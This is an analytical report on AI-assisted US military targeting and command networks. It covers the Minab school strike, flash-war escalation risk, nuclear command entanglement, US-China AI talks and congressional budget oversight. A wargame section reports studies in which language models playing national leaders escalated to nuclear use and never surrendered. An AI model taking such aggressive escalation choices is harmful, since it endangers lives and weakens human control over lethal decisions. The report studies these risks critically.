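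This is a comparison of two organizations, not an experiment. A ship has an experienced captain on board, while a junior officer may be in charge of a Patriot crew, and the two face different threats. Even so, the contrast supports CSET's point that training and rules can change how people use similar machines. The Vincennes shows that a crew closely involved in the decision can still get it wrong.

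### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school came on the first morning of the war with Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

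Published death tolls range from 157 to 182. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars also lists at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead in March, and later accounts at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. A separate UN communication in July gave a total of at least 168, which matches the Iranian figure for children alone, so one of the two may have mislabeled the other's number.

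The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation in March. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the command then investigated further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, news reports including Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not published it by October 23.

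The basic error seems to have been an outdated record. The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, on land that had once been part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but other staff missed the note and the relevant computer systems were not connected. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the military label. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

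Public accounts often run together several different claims about AI's part in the strike.

| Claim | Evidence by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site | Several news organizations report this from people familiar with the inquiry |
| Maven included the site among its recommended targets | Bloomberg reports this from people involved in the internal review |
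| Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | The same Bloomberg sources |
| An AI model misidentified the school | No public evidence, and the wrong label was apparently already in the records |
| The language model Claude picked the school | Reports link it to the first day's target list as a whole, but not to this site |
| A person approved the strike | Likely, and retired general David Petraeus believes so, but the Pentagon has not published a finding |

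Semafor's sources blamed people, while Bloomberg's described excessive trust in Maven. Both accounts can be right. If the reports are accurate, people failed to update a record, Maven generated a recommendation from it, and other people treated that recommendation as a reason for confidence, even though it added no evidence that the record was correct.

The role of speed is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. But the school was a fixed building, probably on a list prepared before the war, so nobody had to decide within minutes of finding it. Giving a reviewer 29 minutes instead of six would not have helped if the reviewer only looked at the same old record for longer. The reviewer needed a recent photograph or someone whose job was to look for civilians.

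Bloomberg reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and it linked their absence to staff cuts. Wes Bryant, who advised on targeting at the Pentagon's civilian protection center until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". On that view, Maven was an efficient way to carry out a process that had already lost some of its checks.

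### Whether speed can leave room for judgment

Supporters of AI targeting reply that the software saves time, which people can then spend on difficult cases. Suppose the 20 reviewers spend five minutes on each routine target and divide the rest of their time among the difficult ones, which make up a tenth of the total. They have about four hours for each difficult target when there are 1,000 targets a day, but less than 13 minutes when there are 5,000.

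This works only if someone can tell which cases are difficult. The school in Minab could easily have passed as routine because the records placed it in a known military compound. A sorting rule based on the software's confidence would have the same weakness. A better rule would also send a target for careful review if its record was old, civilians lived or worked nearby, or recent images differed from earlier ones.

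Software could do much of that checking. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Computers are well suited to comparing satellite images for new walls, as long as the check uses different data from the recommendation. But the missing civilian-harm assessment at Minab suggests that saved time doesn't automatically go to review.

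Commanders can also exercise judgment before the fighting starts. They can restrict a weapon to one area, forbid attacks near hospitals or require a senior officer's approval when civilians may be present. For a ship defending itself against missiles, decisions made calmly in advance are probably better than approvals given in seconds. But such limits depend on what people knew when they wrote them, so a no-strike list won't protect a school that nobody has put on it.

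The Patriot incidents also show that a setting can stay in place after the conditions that justified it have changed. Automatic fire makes sense during a heavy missile attack, but it is much riskier when many friendly aircraft are flying. Someone therefore has to decide when to change the limits on automatic fire, and needs enough information to notice that the situation has changed.

The third reply is that slower, less automated processes also kill people by mistake. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike in Kabul, which killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. Before the Kabul strike, drone crews followed the victim's car for about eight hours and mistook innocent stops for preparations for an attack. In 1999, American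 aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners relied on databases that did not show the embassy's current address. That mistake, made long before Maven, closely resembles the one in Minab.

People can also err when all their sources agree. In 2009, Ray Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized his men to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks AI might have prevented the mistake by flagging contradictions in the data. He still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close combat, where a soldier may have to judge whether a child beside a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

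These cases show that human targeting wasn't safe before AI, but they don't show that faster targeting is safer. Suppose better software cuts mistaken strikes from one in 500 to one in 1,000 but lets a military strike five times as many targets. The military would then make two and a half times as many mistakes. If it instead struck the same targets and finished sooner, it would make half as many. To find out which is closer to the truth, outsiders would need the error rates for similar targets with and without the software, and the Pentagon has published neither.

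## Escalation when both sides decide at machine speed

A mistaken strike on a powerful rival could start a war or widen one. Escalation is an increase in how violent a conflict is or how far it spreads. It is inadvertent when a government takes a deliberate step without realizing how seriously the other side will treat it. Crisis stability is high when neither side has much reason to attack first. This is the case when both sides could absorb an attack and still hit back, because neither loses much by waiting.

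The former Pentagon official Paul Scharre worries that AI could weaken this stability. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he asked whether there could be a "flash war", in which machines interact so fast that the fighting escalates in ways people struggle to control. The term is an analogy to the 2010 "flash crash" in the American stock market.

### What the flash crash has in common with war

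On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered in less than an hour. During the fall, a fund manager's program was selling E-Mini contracts, which track the value of a stock index. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for nine minutes. They then sold heavily themselves and traded contracts back and forth with one another.

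The extra trading made the program sell faster. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program with a 9% rule sells 900 in the next. If computers then trade contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new buyers have appeared. Each rule may have seemed reasonable to the firm that chose it, but together they drove prices down.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the original program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Regulators then introduced similar trading halts, known as circuit breakers, for individual shares. Their staff released the main findings on September 30, almost five months after the crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*,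 2010). Leaders in a military crisis would have far less time to work out what had happened.

The analogy holds best for the interaction between rules. Even a military that tests its own software thoroughly can't test how that software will interact with a rival's secret software. For example, one side's drones might move closer whenever they detect a missile radar, while the other side's radars switch on whenever drones approach. Each response would trigger the next, and neither side may have foreseen the combination.

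However, much of war is slower than trading. Missiles take minutes to arrive and fleets take days, so people can often intervene. A runaway exchange is more plausible in cyberattacks, in jamming, or between drones and missile defenses that are already close together. Hoehn warned that cyber and electromagnetic operations in particular could become too quick for human decisions. The damage would also last longer than a fall in share prices, because a sunk ship is a permanent loss, while share prices could recover because the companies behind them had not changed.

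The biggest difference between stock markets and battlefields is that an exchange can halt everyone's trading at once. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguard. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes one that would automatically limit what AI systems may do once fighting passes a set intensity. But a military that paused alone could lose ships while its enemy kept firing, and an enemy that knew the threshold could trigger the pause on purpose. A narrower limit that stopped machines from starting new attacks but let them shoot down incoming missiles would be less risky for one side to adopt alone.

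Some safety rules are useful even without a rival's cooperation. In a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, experts considered how to prevent collisions between American and Chinese drones and uncrewed vessels. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China rejected them or cheated, Breaking Defense reported.

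### How a false alarm could outrun its correction

The argument for expecting a flash war begins with the fear of deciding more slowly than an opponent. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, imagined competitors who hand their decisions to machines and asked, as quoted by Rodriguez, if "their decisions are bad, but they're faster, how would we respond?" This fear can influence what governments buy whether or not faster decisions win wars.

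A government that fears being slower than its adversary has a reason to delegate more decisions in advance. The JADC2 strategy does some of this through pre-approved authorities. These authorities do not have to be given to machines, and they can forbid actions as well as permit them. But an official who approves a response beforehand does so without seeing the event, and software can follow a fixed rule more easily than an instruction to use good judgment.

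Delegating decisions to machines becomes dangerous because people need time to reconsider and to signal restraint. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a missile warning center, watched his computer report one American launch and then four more. He reported a false alarm, though he could not be certain. The satellites' software had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile engines, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. A machine instructed to retaliate after five warnings would have retaliated. A government that pulls back its ships to signal restraint also has to wait for the other side to notice, interpret the move and send new orders.

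The last step, that an error would spread before leaders could stop it, is the least certain. Many military accidents have not led to war. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States and Iran did not fight a wider war, and leaders on both sides had time to choose their response. A flash war would require several delegated responses, each setting off the next.

Two sensible governments could create those conditions. In a simple example, two navies, A and B, face each other in a narrow sea, and whichever fires first would destroy many of the other's launchers. When either navy is warned that the other is about to fire, it needs 4 minutes to gather data and pass orders. It also spends 6 minutes checking the warning with a patrol aircraft, which needs at least 5 minutes to get a proper look.

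| Stage | A's response (minutes) | A's time to check | B's response (minutes) | B's time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Both buy software that handles data and orders in 1 minute | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| A shortens its check to get ahead | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| B shortens its check further | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A matches B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Each time a navy cuts its decision time, it avoids being slower than the other in a real attack. By the end, the two navies are equally fast, and neither has the 5 minutes its aircraft needs.

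Suppose each navy receives two false alarms during the crisis. A full check catches 95% of false alarms and a short one catches 60%. If the four alarms are independent, the chance that at least one leads to an attack rises from 19% with full checks to 87% with short ones. If A alone goes back to the full check, the chance falls only to 68%, because B may still attack on a false alarm.

Both navies gave up the time for the check because they feared losing their launchers, not because the software took it away. If the launchers were hidden or could survive an attack, either navy could risk waiting for its aircraft, and both would be under much less pressure to race.

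### Wargames and language-model simulations

No one has fought a flash war, so the evidence comes from wargames. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, an American research organization, ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their machines had, so delegation can itself serve as a threat. RAND judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. The study was exploratory and drew on a single wargame, so it shows that such escalation can happen but not how likely it is.

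Later researchers let language models make the decisions. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy leaders of their nations. All five escalated to some degree early on, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly because it started this line of research.

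That study had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was presented.

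In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

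Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Payne scored each action by severity, with 175 for nuclear posturing and 850 for threatening a strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2's highest score per game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

The deadlines in these games set a final turn and did not reduce the time the models had to think. A losing player facing a deadline would soon lose for good, so this result is better evidence that desperation makes models dangerous than that haste does. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

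The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne added random accidents that made a chosen action more severe without telling the opponent that the change was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear actions into all-out war. These accidents illustrate how a rival could mistake an error for a decision, but their frequency depended on Payne's settings and is not an estimate of how often real accidents happen.

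A different setup can produce almost the opposite result. In Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match an opponent's move or escalate. They chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of questions, giving eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

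Part of the gap between 95% and 2% exists because the studies counted different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The reward for escalating and the use of different models may explain much of the rest.

The inconsistency of the answers may matter more to a military staff than the averages. Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear answers between runs. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real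 policies.

None of these experiments shows how often AI advice would lead a real staff to escalate. A staff can ask follow-up questions, consult other sources and reject the advice, although automation bias may make it less likely to do so. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. They recommend testing each system as staffs would use it, with its own instructions, documents and tools.

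A better experiment would randomly assign experienced officers to handle the same crisis with or without AI advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that came close. The games randomly assigned players with at least ten years' experience, but varied what the players knew about a rival's AI rather than whether the players themselves received AI advice.

### Nuclear command and control on shared networks

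The most serious consequences of a false alarm would involve nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon has planned from early on to connect JADC2 with the systems that control them. National leaders use these systems, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), to order the use of nuclear weapons and to prevent unauthorized or accidental launches. By some estimates, NC3 includes more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025).

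The Department of Defense strategy lists integration with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as one of JADC2's five lines of effort but covers it in a single sentence, which calls for integration "where appropriate". Breaking Defense (2022) called this unsurprising because the subject is highly classified.

Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that the military could not completely separate conventional from nuclear command and control: "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that." Shared systems give nuclear orders more routes if some links fail. Richard added that parts of nuclear command must meet a higher standard than ordinary command systems, C4ISRNET (2022) reported. An Air Force general later made a similar case for using work on JADC2 to modernize NC3, but analysts had serious questions about how to defend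 the network, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command*.

When conventional and nuclear forces share systems, an attack meant to win a conventional battle could also damage nuclear command. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that this could cause inadvertent escalation in a war between the United States and China or Russia. For example, China might disable an American satellite to stop it from directing ships. If the same satellite also warned of nuclear launches, American leaders might think China was preparing a nuclear attack.

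AI-assisted targeting could make this mistake more likely. Software that ranks targets by their value in a conventional battle would put a dual-use radar or satellite near the top unless someone had recorded its nuclear role. A quick campaign could also destroy several such systems before officials realized how the losses looked to the other side.

*Unraveling Entanglement*, a 2023 RAND study for the Air Force by Snyder and Blanc, considers these fears overstated. It found that the United States never fully separated nuclear and conventional command during the Cold War. Some sharing is unavoidable because radars generally can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Separating the systems would not reassure a rival, who could not verify the separation without constant, intrusive inspections.

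But Snyder and Blanc also identify ways sharing adds risk. Having many backup systems lowers the stakes of attacking any one of them, so an enemy may be more willing to try. A president surprised by how much an attack has disabled might escalate too early. The enemy also has fewer clear ways to show restraint if almost every command system has some nuclear role. Snyder and Blanc recommend that planners work out in advance how the network would degrade under attack and tell leaders what to expect. The advice is sensible, but it depends on planners predicting the damage correctly.

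### When faster warning gives leaders more time

Speed can also reduce these risks, because earlier and clearer warning leaves leaders more time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If detecting it, confirming the launch and briefing the president take 15 minutes, the president has 15 left. Software that cuts those steps to 5 minutes would leave the president 25. In the example of the two navies, if both still took 10 minutes to respond, the time saved by the software would give each 9 minutes to check the warning instead of 6.

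Better data fusion could also expose false alarms. Petrov had to judge warnings from one satellite system. Software that immediately compared them with data from independent sensors might have given him better grounds for doubt. Leaders who trust their warning systems have less reason to assume the worst when a single sensor reports an attack.

This is a good argument for faster warning but a weaker one for a network that also speeds up attacks. The sensors that detect an enemy's launch can also help find its launchers beforehand. If China believed that American software could locate its mobile missiles within minutes, it might prepare to fire them sooner in a crisis, so clearer information for the United States would leave China with less time. The belief could have this effect even if it were wrong. According to a RAND account of expert workshops, stability depends on what rivals think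 AI can do as well as on what it can actually do. Many of the experts also worried that an adversary could hack even a very capable system, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs, in which case a fast warning might be false.

What the Pentagon connects to CJADC2 partly determines whether it gives leaders more time. Sharing warning data with a force that can survive a first strike should make it easier for leaders to wait. But using the same data to hunt a rival's nuclear missiles would pressure the rival to act first.

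### What the United States and China have agreed

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. The US Congress has also legislated on the subject.

At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written summary. The statement did not cover warning systems, AI advice or conventional weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios.

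A much broader understanding followed in November, but the evidence for it is mostly spoken remarks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", short for superintelligence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower commitment about major strikes and notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

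Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase doesn't mention weapons, and it could cover anything from a person approving each attack to a person setting a machine's limits once a year.

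Even a precise text would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need software and records that both militaries keep secret to learn whether an officer really reviewed a machine's recommendation. The incident channel is more modest and easier to test, since either government could use it the next time two drones collide.

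## Congress on cost, requirements and management

Congress controls the money for CJADC2, but the Pentagon has never given it a single budget line, a total cost or one manager to question. The Congressional Research Service raised the problem early. In January 2022 Hoehn listed eight issues for Congress, which come down to these questions:

1. How can Congress judge JADC2 spending before the Pentagon has approved requirements or estimated costs?
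2. How much is the Pentagon spending, given that it has no official program or budget request?
3. What should it spend money on first, and is it neglecting anything?
4. How will the services' and allies' communications systems work together?
5. Should the future network favor high throughput, low latency or resistance to jamming?
6. What part should AI play in decisions?
7. Which units and weapons would the services have to add or give up?
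8. Who should manage the work?

Outside analysts disagreed about what to fund first. Some wanted better radios and datalinks. Others preferred AI software that would change how commanders make decisions, or automated tools for managing radio frequencies during an attack.

The Army keeps many of its logistics units in the reserves, so it would probably have to mobilize reservists in a major war. Even if a commander can choose a plan in minutes, the truck drivers needed to carry it out might not be available for weeks.

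### Why a concept is hard to oversee

An ordinary acquisition program has a baseline, which sets out what the Pentagon will buy, when and for how much. Suppose the baseline calls for 100 radars by 2028 for $2 billion. If the manager later offers 80 radars by 2030 for the same money, Congress can see the problem and cut the program or demand an explanation.

JADC2 had no baseline. The Joint Staff told Hoehn in April 2021 that it was not a program of record and that they did not intend to make it one. The cross-functional team said in briefings that it was not "a noun", according to GAO. Hoehn thought the Pentagon was unlikely to account for the spending in detail unless Congress required it.

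The money was also spread across many accounts. For fiscal 2022 the Army asked for $106.8 million for Project Convergence, split between its operations and research budgets. The Navy put Project Overmatch in three classified budget lines. Calculating the total would have required access to classified figures and a rule for deciding which projects to include.

To get more information, Congress used section 157 of the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act to order the Pentagon to produce requirements for JADC2 by April 2021. Requirements are formal statements of what a system must be able to do. The armed services and appropriations committees also cut the funding requested for related work, especially the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System and 5G research.

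Nine months after the deadline, Hoehn was still asking how Congress could judge the spending without validated requirements. The cross-functional team did not finish its initial capabilities document until October 2024, three and a half years late.

Budget cuts give officials a reason to answer Congress's questions, but they can also take money from the experiments that would show which requirements are realistic. Cutting one service's project leaves the others running, so Congress can't stop or fix the concept by rejecting a single request.

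### What it costs

Published estimates differ because they include different things. The US fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

| Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2022 | Programs that one analyst found through a keyword search |
| About $22.5 billion | Fiscal 2017 to 2021 | A data company's broad count, including some other federal agencies |
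| Over $1.4 billion | Fiscal 2025 request | What the Pentagon requested for CJADC2 activities |
| About $3.3 billion | Fiscal 2026 request | The Army's next-generation network alone |
| $2.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 request | The Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network |

The $1.2 billion estimate came from Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Hoehn thought it might be too low, because a keyword search can miss relevant programs and much of the Navy's work is classified. The $22.5 billion estimate, from the defense data company Govini, averages $4.5 billion a year, almost four times Sharp's figure. Hoehn thought it might be too high, because it included agencies such as NASA and technologies that the Pentagon may not consider part of JADC2.

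Neither analyst had an official definition to follow. If a $500 million satellite carries both routine messages and target data, an analyst could reasonably count all of its cost, part of it or none.

The Pentagon's totals have the same problem. Its request for all CJADC2 activities in fiscal 2025 was less than half of what the Army alone requested for its new network a year later. The earlier total probably left out many of the radios and computers that CJADC2 depends on but that units would need anyway, though spending may also have jumped.

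The fiscal 2027 request shows more of the software spending. It includes over $2 billion for Mission Command Applications, which pays for software licenses, engineering support and cloud computing, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The Pentagon had planned to spend about $103 million on the program in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. It expects to ask for more than $1.9 billion a year from 2028 through 2031, which would bring the five-year total to over $9.6 billion.

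Maven accounts for more than $1.5 billion of the 2027 figure. Another $60 million is for a command center that runs in a web browser, for users with poor connections. The $2.3 billion that CSIS reports for Maven and the Joint Fires Network overlaps with this program, so adding the two totals would count Maven twice.

Officials attribute the increase to Maven's change from a quickly deployed product to a program of record. Some of the increase may reflect a change in accounting, if the central budget now covers licenses that individual commands used to buy. Either way, Congress can now approve, cut or attach conditions to a large, identifiable budget item.

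### What Congress did with the 2027 request

Congress handles defense spending through an authorization act, which sets policy and recommends amounts, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. McDougall (2026) reports in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* that three of the four committees responsible had marked up the administration's request by August 2026.

On November 15, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate's appropriations bill was still a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026)), so Congress had not settled the Maven request. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee said it wanted to add about $92 billion to the discretionary request and gave examples of where the money should go,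 including munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding. Command and control software was not among the examples, although the list was not meant to be complete.

Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate each released a version of the authorization bill on December 8, with differences still to resolve. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), doesn't mention CJADC2 or Maven in any section heading under procurement or research. The closest heading is section 237, "Demonstration of warfighting data ecosystem". The House may still have approved the request, because such bills put most dollar amounts in separate funding tables.

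Section 143 of the same bill would limit the retirement of the E-3 AWACS, one of the few expensive command aircraft that JADC2's planners considered too vulnerable. Congress would therefore pay to keep part of the old command system while the Pentagon builds its replacement.

The Senate Appropriations Committee also objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money. Almost a year after Congress passed a large package of such funding in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. Reliance on one-time money also affects CJADC2. Federal Budget IQ lists $400 million for the Joint Fires Network and related tools in a package of supplemental defense funding. One-time money can pay for a prototype, but software licenses and equipment repairs need funding every year after that.

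### The Joint Tactical Radio System

The Pentagon had already tried to connect the services through a conventional acquisition program, the Joint Tactical Radio System, which went badly. The program began in the mid-1990s and was meant to replace 25 to 30 families of radios, many of which could not communicate with one another. Soldiers would load software to make one new radio imitate several older models, and engineers could upgrade it without redesigning the hardware. The Pentagon divided the work into five groups, each led by a service or Special Operations Command, and a joint office managed the overall design.

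A new high-capacity waveform for the radios needed a lot of memory and processing power, which used more electricity and produced more heat. Cooling the electronics made the radios bigger and heavier. In 2005, Hoehn recounts, GAO found that the radio for vehicles and helicopters exceeded the helicopters' limits on size, weight and peak power by as much as 80%. Its expected range was 3 kilometers instead of the required 10. To connect two units 30 kilometers apart, the Army would have needed nine relay radios between them instead of two.

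The radio was also hard to secure. Its encryption ran in software, which hackers might attack, and each radio had to handle several levels of classified information. The National Security Agency worried about connections to allies' radios. According to one report, the new radio could receive signals from older American radios, but the older radios could not receive its signals. The Army considered using 19 waveforms to solve this, although it had planned for the vehicle radio to store only four to eight.

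Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon acquisition official, canceled the program in October 2011. He explained that planners had not understood how hard it would be to build large networks of moving radios with the technology of the time. He also thought the ground vehicle radio was unlikely to meet the services' needs at an affordable price. By then the Pentagon had spent about $15 billion over 15 years, and Hoehn reports that the program required another $13 billion when it was canceled.

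The comparison with CJADC2 is fair in some ways. Planners of both efforts assumed that technology would mature on schedule, and they had to make their systems work with old equipment, allies and several levels of secrecy. The comparison is a particularly good warning against buying one new radio for everybody.

But CJADC2 doesn't depend on a single device, so the Pentagon can drop a bad application without losing the rest. Clark and Patt also think software-defined radios have improved enough to remove much of the old obstacle. The radio program's failure was easier to see, though, because anyone could compare the 3 kilometers it achieved with the 10 required. CJADC2 has no equivalent number, so it could fall just as far short without Congress knowing.

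### What GAO found in 2025

GAO reported in January 2023 that each military department was running its own command and control project. For its April 2025 report, GAO interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands. It concluded that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding its investments or measuring progress.

The cross-functional team had produced documents including a strategy, an implementation plan, two campaign plans and several technical guides. But Air Force officials and some combatant command officials said these had not changed how they thought about command and control. Several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Officials at Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead U.S. forces in a war with China, were among those asking which capabilities to put first.

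A useful framework would include testable goals. For example, the Pentagon could require a Navy ship to receive an Army radar's track within two seconds in 95% of trials under jamming. Officials could then judge whether a proposed radio or software license would bring the services closer to that goal. They couldn't make that judgment using "Keep track of targets over time", one of the functions in the October 2024 document.

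GAO also found that units weren't sharing what they learned. The XVIII Airborne Corps made 62 software updates in ten months during a deployment and reported a 600% improvement in "software efficiency". Corps officials said other units would have trouble copying the approach because nobody had written formal guidelines for it. Without guidelines, another unit could easily spend money solving a problem the corps had already solved.

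The officials GAO interviewed did not know of anyone working on several of the biggest obstacles, including secrecy rules that CJADC2's leaders had no authority to change. This is a more serious weakness than a missing document, since even a good plan won't help much if nobody has the power to carry it out.

GAO recommended that the secretary of defense:

- create a framework to guide investments and track progress
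- set up a way to share lessons from experiments and operations
- identify and address the main obstacles

The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first. It said that capability portfolio management, a process for reviewing related investments together, would give the secretary the necessary information. GAO accepted that this could largely satisfy the first recommendation, but the Pentagon had not fully applied the process to CJADC2. In July 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, meaning that the Pentagon may have begun work on them but GAO had not confirmed that it had carried them out.

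The DoD inspector general's July 2025 report on sharing data with allies found that the Air Force had not clearly defined what its common network, SABRE, had to do. As a result, the inspector general could not determine how far SABRE would support CJADC2. Program staff said that this kind of software was unlikely ever to have a clear end point.

That is a reasonable description of software, which developers keep updating as long as people use it. But the Air Force could still define the first version worth using, as the inspector general recommended. Air Force officials agreed and expected to finish by August 2025. The recommendation was still open when the inspector general published the report.

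### Dependence on one supplier

Officials from several organizations told GAO they feared "vendor lock" with one contractor's AI software, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was using in its experiments. Vendor lock means a customer can't change suppliers without great cost or disruption. GAO did not name the contractor, but the description fits Palantir, which makes Maven.

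Lock-in can let a supplier raise its price without losing the customer. Suppose the Pentagon pays $1.5 billion a year for software, and switching to a rival that charges the same price would cost $1 billion in new engineering and training. If the supplier then raises its price by 10%, the Pentagon would pay an extra $750 million over five years, which is less than the cost of switching.

The Pentagon's commitment to Maven has grown quickly. According to DefenseScoop, the contract it signed with Palantir in May 2024 was worth up to $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Its 2027 request for Maven, which covers a single year, exceeds that ceiling.

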